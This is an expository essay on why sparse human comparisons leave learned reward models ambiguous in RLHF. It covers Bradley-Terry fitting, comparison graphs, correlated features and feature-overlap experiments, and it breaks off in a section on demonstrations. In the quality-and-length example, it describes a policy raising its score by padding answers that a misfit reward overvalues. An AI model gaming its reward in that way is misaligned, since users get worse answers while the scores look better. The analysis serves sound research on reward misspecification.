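# How sparse feedback on text leaves the learned reward ambiguous

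## Feedback on text and how little text it touches

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns each token a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. The program draws one, appends it and repeats. The user's text is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the response. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but answers questions unreliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name but continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with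 further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

Much of that further training relies on human feedback, which comes in two main forms. A demonstration is a response written or chosen as an example of what the model should produce. A comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Comparisons are easier to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) observes that a rater may be unable to say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the better of two with confidence. For some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, software can check the answer, and Lambert describes training on such checks as a newer stage alongside the other two. Software cannot check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so that score has to come from people or from a model that has learned to imitate their judgements.

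### From judgements to a trained model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first train the base model to imitate demonstrations. They then sample pairs of responses from this model, ask people which response in each pair is better, and train a reward model on those judgments. Given a prompt and a response, the reward model outputs a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

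The reward model is usually a language model itself. In the construction that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, developers take the model already trained on demonstrations and add a layer that outputs one number for the whole response. To connect these numbers with human verdicts they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference in reward. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

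$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the verdicts in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

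over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Real judgements need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in such cases the training objective picks out the Bradley-Terry model closest, in an information-theoretic sense, to the actual pattern of preferences.

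In the last step the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The expectation is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The other term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is most trustworthy near the kind of text it trained on. For each prompt the best policy has an exact form:

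$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody computes this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Practical algorithms sample responses, score them and shift the probabilities a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula so that the policy learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so the question of what comparisons leave undetermined applies to DPO too.

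### Counting the texts

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in a response allows $10^5$ choices. A single prompt therefore has $(10^5)^{200} = 10^{1000}$ possible responses of exactly 200 tokens, which is about 150 English words.

Almost all of these are gibberish, so a fairer count leaves them out. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated how many continuations are plausible at each step. Their "branching factor" is the number of equally likely options that would have the same uncertainty as the model's uneven probabilities. It was 4.05 for a model writing stories before any training on demonstrations. Four options at each of 200 steps give $4^{200}$, or about $10^{120}$, responses.

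Feedback training narrows the range. In the same experiment the branching factor fell to 2.35 after training on demonstrations and to 2.17 after training on comparisons, which still leaves about $10^{67}$ stories of that length. On exam questions in science and mathematics, with sampling set to favour likely tokens, Yang and colleagues measured 1.28 for one tuned model. Even that rate, kept up for 200 tokens, gives some $10^{21}$ responses. (These are effective counts of what a model already tends to write. Optimisation against a reward can push the policy toward responses that were rare before.)

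A million comparisons contain at most two million different responses. Even if all of these responses were to the same prompt, they would make up at most two in $10^{114}$ of its $10^{120}$ possible responses.

A million is also more than most projects have. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, puts even well-resourced efforts at hundreds of thousands of judgements at most. Recent datasets mostly fit that description:

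- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model that learned from 82,000 pairs.
- *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses about 136,000 votes from Arena, a public website where people choose between the answers of two models. The votes date from April to July 2025.
- Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used 155,577 comparisons from the same site.
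- The French government's counterpart, which *compar:IA* (2026) describes, had gathered 250,000 votes by February 2026.

Much larger collections exist, but language models do most of the judging in them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and kept 26 million, the largest curated collection they knew of. Those pairs contain at most 52 million responses, which barely changes the share of text that feedback touches. Collecting many pairs for each of a few prompts doesn't change that share much either. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a large reward model stood in for the human judges and labelled 300 separate pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, so each prompt has at most 600 judged responses.

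Feedback touches so few of the $10^{120}$ texts that nearly every score the policy meets in training is an extrapolation, or in Zhao's words "learned rather than observed". The extrapolation can still be correct. If the quality of a response depended in a simple way on ten measurable features, a few thousand well-chosen comparisons could determine the reward for every text. Whether the extrapolation is sound depends partly on coverage, the extent to which the feedback includes the texts, or the combinations of features, on which developers will use the reward. It also depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the data equally well.

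### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it, up to differences that do not matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this definition precise. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a reward $r$ would generate in unlimited quantity, and let $g(r)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$, so several rewards may fit the data without changing the result.

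Comparisons always leave one harmless ambiguity. Adding an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to a reward $r$ shifts the reward of every response to that prompt equally. The differences between responses stay the same, and so do the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal the shift. The best policy is also unchanged, because the shift multiplies every term in its formula by the same factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$.

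*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small numerical example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The reward recovered from the best policy is 0.76 too low for both actions at low mileage and 0.10 too high for both at high mileage, but the difference between keeping and replacing is exactly right in each state. These shifts would matter only if the reward were used differently, for example if a developer discarded every prompt whose best response scored below some threshold. The developer would then be selecting prompts partly by an arbitrary constant.

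An answer nobody judged is another matter. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and labellers have compared A with B as often as anyone likes but have never seen C. Two reward models agree on A and B and differ on C. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives these policies:

| Response | Probability before training | Reward, model 1 | Resulting policy | Reward, model 2 | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
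| A | 40% | 1 | 64% | 1 | 30% |
| B | 50% | 0 | 30% | 0 | 14% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 6% | 3 | 56% |

Both models predict that A beats B 73% of the time, so the comparisons fit both equally well. Adding 10 points to every reward in either column would not change its policy. But the policy almost never writes C under one reward and writes it more than half the time under the other.

The KL penalty limits this effect but does not remove it. A response that starts out a million times less likely than A must have a reward $\beta \ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$, higher than A's to become as likely as A. When $\beta$ is 0.1, that is a lead of about 1.4 points, which in the Bradley-Terry model means winning four comparisons in five. An error of ordinary size in the score of an unjudged response is enough to make it as likely as A.

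With only three possible responses, a large enough sample would include C, which had a 10% chance of turning up. With $10^{120}$ possible responses, a type of response that the sampled model hardly ever writes will stay unjudged at any scale a developer can pay for. In practice, its reward is as undetermined as if the model could never write it. Rawat accordingly limits what comparisons identify to reward differences "on the covered comparison support".

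### Noise, bias and identifiability failure

When a reward model scores a bad response highly, the cause may lie in the judgements or in the choice of texts that people judged. Label noise is random error, such as when a labeller misreads, tires or clicks the wrong button. Labelling bias is a consistent preference for something other than the intended quality, such as a confident tone, whether or not the facts are right. In an identifiability failure, the judgements may all be correct, but several rewards fit them equally well and disagree about other texts. Changing the data affects each of these problems differently.

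| | More labels of the same kind | More careful labellers | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Errors average out | Fewer errors | No special benefit |
| Labelling bias | The tilt stays, and the model learns it more exactly | Helps if carelessness caused the tilt | The same labellers carry the tilt over |
| Identifiability failure | The same rewards still fit | The same rewards still fit | Settles the matter if the rival rewards disagree about the new texts |

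Averaging more votes reduces noise. If 70% of labellers would choose A over B, an estimate of that figure from ten votes has a typical error of 14 percentage points, and an estimate from a thousand votes has a typical error of 1.4. Votes cast at random pull the figure towards 50%, which shrinks the learned gap between A and B but does not reverse their order.

More careful labellers may not reduce bias, because if the written instructions favour the wrong thing, a careful labeller will follow them more closely than a careless one. New text helps only if it includes cases where the candidate rewards differ, which in most real data means combinations of features that had not occurred together before.

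Disagreement between labellers is weak evidence of noise. Gârbacea argues that it often reflects real differences in what people want, and gives the example of a group of labellers in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Collecting more votes from that group would only confirm the split. A reward model trained on those votes learns a mild preference for directness, and whether this counts as bias depends on whose preferences the developer meant to capture.

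Real datasets tend to have several of these faults together. Driss and colleagues list spam, bots and inconsistent judgements among the problems of preference data. They address these by learning a weight for each comparison so that the resulting reward model does well on a small set of trusted judgements. On questions in science, mathematics and programming, this cut the reward model's loss on unseen comparisons by 15%. Such weighting can give less weight to bad votes and more to relevant ones, but it cannot provide judgements on kinds of response that appear in none of the comparisons.

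Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on one standard test rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer tests did not reliably rise. They suspect the cause is the training data, which they describe as often narrow in scope, labelled by machine or poorly checked. Narrow data leaves some kinds of text uncovered, machine labels can be biased in the same direction, and poor checking lets both problems through. Their own dataset drew on more than 40 sources, and their human annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. One of the resulting models averaged 79.3 across the seven tests they report in full, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Because the number of labels, the care behind them and the range of text all changed together, we can't tell from this gain which fault had limited the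 earlier models.

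## What comparisons determine and what they leave open

If labellers compare two answers to a prompt, A and B, but never a third answer, C, their comparisons don't constrain the reward of C, because the training loss for that prompt depends only on $r(A) - r(B)$. If the reward model stored a separate score for each answer, C would keep its initial score.

A few comparisons of C with B would fix this, even without comparing C with A. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each gap in reward is then 1 point, so A leads C by 2 points and should beat it 88% of the time.

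### The comparison graph

Statisticians represent the comparisons as a graph in which each text is a node and an edge joins any two texts that someone has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines identifiability in terms of this graph. If a chain of edges connects every text to every other, unlimited repetitions of the comparisons determine all the scores up to one common constant. If the graph falls into separate parts, each part has its own constant. Raising every score in one part by 10 points then fits the comparisons equally well, so the data don't determine how a text in one part ranks against a text in another.

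Labellers nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, so responses to different prompts are in different parts of the graph. The constant for each prompt is then the shift $c(x)$, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But when the responses to a single prompt fall into several parts, as {A, B} and {C} do, the constants for those parts can change which policy is best.

*Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) ranks 864 pictures that various programs made by redrawing one image in the style of another. In the first round, people compared only pictures made from the same two originals, which left the comparison graph in 72 separate groups of about 12 pictures. The best picture in one group might have been worse than the worst in another, and more votes within the groups could not have revealed this. The researchers therefore added a second round of comparisons across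 groups, which connected all 864 pictures, each linked directly to about 45 others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that language data can have the same gap. If labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no grounds for scoring a poem above a program.

When votes are limited, how two texts are connected matters as well as whether they are connected. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor. They prove that the error in the estimated gap between two texts is at most of the order of the square root of the resistance between them, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that shrinks as the whole graph becomes better connected. Resistances in series add, so longer chains give larger errors. If labellers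 compare two equally good texts 100 times, the typical error in the estimated gap is 0.2 points. If only a chain of ten links joins the two texts, with 100 comparisons on each link and equally good texts throughout, the typical error is 0.63 points, even though labellers have made ten times as many comparisons.

Developers can also weaken the graph by the way they choose pairs. A common shortcut is to sample $N$ responses, pick the best, and pair it with some other response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that as $N$ grows, the graph shrinks towards a star with the best response at its centre. If the partner is the worst response of a sample, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best and worst responses. Comparisons among middling responses then become rare, even though a policy mostly writes such responses early in training.

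A typical dataset also leaves open the size of the score gap between two texts, even when someone has compared them. Ford proved in 1957, as Fang and colleagues recount, that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however one divides the texts into two groups, each group contains a text that has beaten some text in the other. A text that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition, because the loss keeps falling as its score rises. In preference data most responses appear in only one comparison, so the winner of such a comparison has won all its comparisons and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Real reward models give finite gaps because neural networks fit smooth functions, under which similar texts get similar scores. A single verdict therefore fixes at most the direction of the gap, and Kaufmann and colleagues attribute its size to the model's inductive bias.

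### Why a reward model needs features of the text

The Bradley-Terry model comes from ranking players who compete many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) examines what justifies using it on texts that are compared only once. The paper contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot arena, where the players are language models and users vote on their answers. The arena it cites had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. Estimating $N$ scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, far fewer than the arena had. In reward modelling, each text is a player, and $N$ texts usually come with only about $N/2$ comparisons.

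The table quantifies the contrast for the 82,000 pairs used to train the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model, assuming that no response occurs twice. It uses natural logarithms and ignores the constant in front of $N \log N$, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| | Chatbot arena | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Things to score | 130 models | 164,000 responses |
| Comparisons available | 1,700,000 | 82,000 |
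| $N \log N$ | about 630 | about 2,000,000 |
| Must score newcomers | No | Almost always |

More data of the same kind increases the shortfall, because the ratio of $N \log N$ to $N/2$ is $2 \log N$. That ratio is 24 for this dataset and would be 36 for the 52 million responses in the largest curated collection. Better statistical methods will not help either. Sun and colleagues report that the best known methods need $N \log^3 N$ comparisons, and Fang and colleagues describe proofs that lower this to the order of $N \log N$. But $N/2$ comparisons that use each text once leave a graph of $N/2$ separate pairs, and no method can rank texts across pairs from that graph alone.

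Sports analysts have a similar difficulty with a team that has not played yet, so they predict its strength from facts such as its funding or line-up. A reward model likewise predicts a text's reward from its features. In practice these features are the numbers in an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text internally. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and training becomes logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses. There is now one unknown weight per feature, so the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of texts. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model it is 4,096, whether there are 164,000 texts to score or $10^{120}$.

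This is a large gain, but the reward can still be ambiguous. The ambiguity now comes from combinations of features that the comparisons don't test, instead of from gaps in the comparison graph. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, note that comparisons identify only those directions of $w$ that affect some reward difference in the data. If two features always differ by the same amount between the responses being compared, the data determine only the sum of their weights.

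Sun and colleagues also prove that a neural network trained on embeddings will predict preferences correctly, given enough comparisons, if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, but this guarantee is weak. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound falls as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions, and $s$ is a constant that is larger for smoother rewards. With $s = 4$ and $d = 4096$, halving the bound takes about $10^{308}$ times as much data. Reward models learn faster than this, presumably because real preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 things, but the theorem does not cover that extra structure. It also bounds only the average error on pairs drawn like the training pairs, so it does not apply once a policy has moved on to other kinds of text.

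### When quality and length rise together

A small example shows what a gap among features does. Suppose the reward depends on two features, quality $q$ and length $l$:

$$r = w_q\, q + w_l\, l.$$

The true weights are $(1, 0)$, so labellers care about quality and not length. In the data, however, whenever one answer is better than the other by $d$, it is also longer by $d$. The reward difference in every pair is therefore $(w_q + w_l)\,d$. Even unlimited comparisons would determine only that the weights add up to 1, so $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-2, 3)$ would all fit perfectly.

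Training still produces one specific setting of the weights. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the two features have identical differences in every pair, both weights change by the same amount at each step. If both start at zero, they stay equal and end at $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Now the policy writes a padded answer that is 1 lower in quality and 3 higher in length than an ordinary answer. If the ordinary answer scores 0, the padded one should score $-1$, but the learned reward gives it $-0.5 + 1.5 = +1$. People would prefer the ordinary answer 73% of the time, while the reward model predicts 27%. The comparisons contain no information about $w$ in the weights $(w, 1-w)$ that fit the data. With these weights, the padded answer scores $3 - 4w$, which is positive whenever $w$ is below 0.75.

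No labeller has made an error here beyond the ordinary chance in a close judgement. Random errors do something quite different. Suppose that every pair differs by $d = 1$ and that 20% of the labels get flipped. The better answer used to win 73.1% of the time, and now it wins

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 = 0.639,$$

which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.57. The learned sum of the weights falls from 1 to about 0.57, and gradient descent splits it into two equal halves of about 0.285, as before. The padded answer now scores 0.57, which is closer to zero and still on the wrong side. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage exactly, since $(0.639 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.731$. Knowing the flip rate is no help at all with the split.

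Without that knowledge, the shrinkage can be ambiguous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, for a reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response, multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Pairs with a larger difference would help expose flipped labels. At a difference of $d = 5$, the better answer wins 80% of the time if the true sum is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, but 94% of the time if the true sum is 0.57 and no labels are flipped. Both percentages stay the same however the sum is divided between quality and length.

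A labelling bias toward length can also produce exactly these data. If the true weights were $(0.5, 0.5)$, every pair would have the same win rate as before. Someone who has only the comparisons cannot tell whether labellers like long answers or like good answers that happened to be long. Measuring a preference for length therefore requires data in which the two features do not always vary together.

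In real data, features are rarely perfectly correlated. Suppose the differences in quality and length are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.95. Some pairs now have a better answer that is also shorter, so unlimited data would identify both weights, which it could not do if the correlation were exactly 1. But the variance of the estimated length weight is about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated features, a factor of $1/(1 - 0.95^2)$. With 1,000 comparisons, the typical error in that weight rises from 0.07 to 0.22, and getting back to 0.07 would take about 10,000 comparisons of the same kind.

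*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports this limit in experiments with simulated robots. In the training comparisons, the features that mattered were correlated with others that didn't, and the tests removed that correlation. Standard reward models improved only marginally as the number of comparisons grew, up to 2,000, because each new comparison reinforced their reliance on the wrong features. When the task was picking up an object, a standard Bradley-Terry model ranked 54% of test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

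### Feature overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, to work out what data would determine the reward of unseen text. In a drug trial, doctors assign a treatment and record an outcome. Here the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the labeller's choice. Each labeller has a potential choice for every pair of texts they might have seen, but the data include only their choices for the pairs they did see.

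Three assumptions would let a statistician infer the missing choices from the recorded ones. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the labeller would make whenever shown those texts. Unconfoundedness means that which texts people see is unrelated to what they like. This can fail when users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer those answers because they are experts. Positivity means that every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing in the data. If all three assumptions hold, the expected choice for any combination is the average of the choices recorded for it.

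For raw text, positivity fails in practice because almost every triple would have no observations to average. This is true even though a language model gives nearly every string a probability above zero, which is all the formal condition requires.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to features instead of texts. They first assume latent sufficiency, meaning that the text affects the reward only through a list of features. Some belong to the prompt, such as the topic or the kind of task, and others to the response, such as factual correctness, tone or length. They also assume feature overlap, which they call latent positivity, meaning that every combination of prompt features with the features of two responses has some chance of occurring. Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions let them prove that the expected choice for an unseen triple equals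 the average choice among observed triples with the same features. For example, the score of a new letter of condolence can come from old letters that match it in tact, length and every other listed feature.

The list has to include the prompt's features because the value of the response's features depends on them. A summary should be more concise than a short story, so there is no single best level of conciseness. The data must therefore include both concise and wordy summaries, and both concise and wordy stories. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention some combinations that hardly ever occur in practice, such as an informal answer to a professional question or an answer that is both complete and succinct.

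Feature overlap is a much weaker assumption than positivity on raw text, but requiring every combination of features to occur is still impractical. With 5 yes-or-no features for the prompt and 20 for each of the two responses, there are $2^{45}$ combinations, or about 35 trillion. Reward models can work without most of these combinations because they also assume a form for the reward, for example that features add up. In that case, the data only need to vary in every direction among the features. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything that drives the choices, but it also makes it more likely that some combination never occurs.

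Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how limited overlap affects a real reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset where responses are scored separately from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and computed every label from it. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs that varied in how strongly the differences in the two scores within each pair were correlated. The reward model was a small network on top of Llama-3-8B embeddings, trained on only the texts and labels. They ran one test on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and another on only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

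| Correlation in training | Share of conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

(The shares in the second column come from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give for normally distributed scores, $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so they are approximate for this dataset.)

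As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy falls by less than 2 points on familiar pairs and by almost 7 on conflicting pairs. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see only the smaller drop. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what an ordinary developer would get.

Conflicting pairs are harder regardless of correlation, because the two features partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. That probably accounts for most of the 4.8-point gap in the first row, where the features are uncorrelated. Unlimited data would also determine the reward, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say, because about one pair in seven conflicts even at a correlation of 0.9. The reward is therefore not strictly non-identifiable, and the experiment corresponds to the correlation of 0.95 in the quality-and-length example. Apart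 from ties, which they broke at random, every label was correct, so label noise cannot explain the losses.

In another experiment, they removed the overlap altogether. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless, each on their own kind of prompt. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of responses to prompts meant to provoke harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar told their reward models whether to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often that goal matched the kind of prompt in 30,000 training comparisons. When it always matched, all three model designs were 64% to 68% accurate on matching test pairs and 53% to 55% accurate on mismatched pairs.

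One of the three designs had an extra training goal that discouraged it from representing the kind of prompt. With 10% mismatched pairs in training, this design reached 58.9% on mismatched test pairs, against 55.9% for the plain design. With none, it reached 53.5%, slightly worse than the plain design's 54.9%. The extra goal helped the design use overlap in the training data but could not make up for a lack of it.

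### Similarity as a set of extra edges

So far we have taken the features as given. In a real reward model, most of them come from pretraining. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to include pretraining in the comparison graph. Its graph, called an induced Bayesian network, has a node for every possible response to a prompt and two kinds of edge. One kind comes from comparisons. The other joins two responses whose rewards are related before anyone has judged either, for instance because the responses mean nearly the same thing. To define these edges, Qiu and colleagues consider all the reward functions that fine-tuning the pretrained model could produce. They connect two responses if, across those functions, the reward of one carries more than some minimum of information about the reward of the other.

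With these edges, a chain can connect texts that nobody has compared. It runs from one unseen response to a similar response that somebody judged, across a comparison to the response it was judged against, and on to the second unseen response. Every step adds uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues define the inference distance between two responses as the uncertainty along the best path between them, and they measure a dataset by its average inference distance over all pairs of responses. In a good dataset, most texts are a short path from a comparison. Nobody computes these paths in actual training. Comparisons affect the scores of unseen texts through the network's shared parameters, because a step that changes one text's score changes others too.

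Qiu and colleagues used this picture to compare two ways of generating responses for labellers. The usual chain-based method samples each response separately. In their tree-based method, the model writes an opening, continues it in two or more ways, and keeps branching, so that many responses share their first part. They prove that trees give smaller inference distances when tasks are very diverse and comparisons are few. The advantage can reach a factor of order $\log n / \log\log n$ for $n$ comparisons, which is about 4 for $n = 20{,}000$ if we ignore constants. For the same diverse tasks, chains give smaller distances when comparisons are plentiful. The two methods are equal in the other cases they analysed.

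Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, with about 20,000 comparisons for each way of generating responses. Policies trained with the tree-based reward models beat those trained with the chain-based ones in 74% of conversations, 63% of mathematics problems and 58% of summaries. GPT-4 did both the labelling and the final judging. The result supports tree-shaped data more than the theory behind it. When two responses shared an opening, they gave GPT-4 that opening as context so that it would focus on the part that differed. This may have improved the labels, which would also raise the win rate.

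Qiu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward differences converge to the true human ones for all texts. A more basic limit of the theory is that this proof assumes the similarity edges are correct, and nobody has measured those edges in a real model. For example, a valid mathematical proof and a copy with one wrong sign are nearly identical as texts. If the pretrained model treats them as near neighbours, a high reward for the valid proof will produce a very confident prediction of a high reward for the flawed copy.

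### Coverage of texts and coverage of features

Every learning system sees only a tiny share of its possible inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take about $10^{362{,}000}$ forms, yet a million labelled photographs are enough to train a useful classifier. Sparse coverage alone is therefore not enough to show that learning will fail.

The count is right, but coverage of texts is always close to zero, so we can't use the figure to predict whether a particular reward model will fail. Coverage of features matters instead, and researchers can measure it once they have chosen the features. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proposes a single measure, connectivity, for both settings. It is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the texts where the reward will be used. If each text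 has its own separate score, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it reduces to how much the training pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. In the quality-and-length example, that variation is 1 when the two features are uncorrelated, 0.05 when their correlation is 0.95, and zero when they are perfectly correlated.

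The same work measured connectivity for four public datasets. It trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each and tested them all on general requests from UltraFeedback, with a strong reward model supplying the correct answers. The margin in the table is the size of the reward differences each model learned.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
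| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF concentrate on safety and cover general requests poorly. SHP covers general requests better and performs better, despite its smaller margins. Results from four datasets are at most suggestive of a link between connectivity and performance, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity slightly outperforms the next lowest. In the same work's experiments on artificial data, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

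The weak point in the reply is its assumption that the features are already settled. The connectivity figures in the table are for one Llama model's embeddings and could differ for another model's. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also have to assume that a sufficient list of features exists, and they warn that learning the list from the same comparisons can lead to a confound being listed instead of the true cause. For the same reason, methods that claim to recover the true features need another source of information.

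In the quality-and-length example, suppose the reward model represents length in units that make its numbers $k$ times as large. The texts and labels are unchanged, but gradient descent from zero moves a weight faster when its feature has larger numbers, so it ends with a different split of the reward between quality and length.

| Scale of length in the representation | Effective weight on quality | Effective weight on length | Score of the padded answer (true score −1) |
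|---|---|---|---|
| Half ($k = 0.5$) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Equal ($k = 1$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Double ($k = 2$) | 0.2 | 0.8 | +2.2 |

All three reward models fit the comparisons perfectly, but they differ on whether padding an answer makes it better or worse. The scale of a feature in an embedding comes from pretraining and was not chosen to settle this question.

The photograph classifier also has the advantage that its users keep taking much the same kind of photographs as before, whereas a policy changes its own text in whatever direction raises the reward. Under the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, the easiest way to raise the score may well be to add length without changing quality. The training data contain no pair of texts that differ in length but not in quality.

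## Demonstrations: many rewards behind the same written examples

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration doesn't include a worse alternative. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations alone to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrator's actions. Usually more than one reward fits, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that every such inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward.

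Written examples leave the reward ambiguous for two reasons. First, even if we knew exactly how likely the demonstrator was to write each possible text, we couldn't determine the reward of each token. Second, in practice we have only a few texts, so we can't determine the reward of whole responses either.

### Writing as a path through a tree

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as such a sequence. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. Each action leads to exactly one new state, the old text with the token added. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the possible texts form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a finished response at the end of each path. Each token can have its own reward, and the reward of a response is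 the sum of the token rewards along its path.

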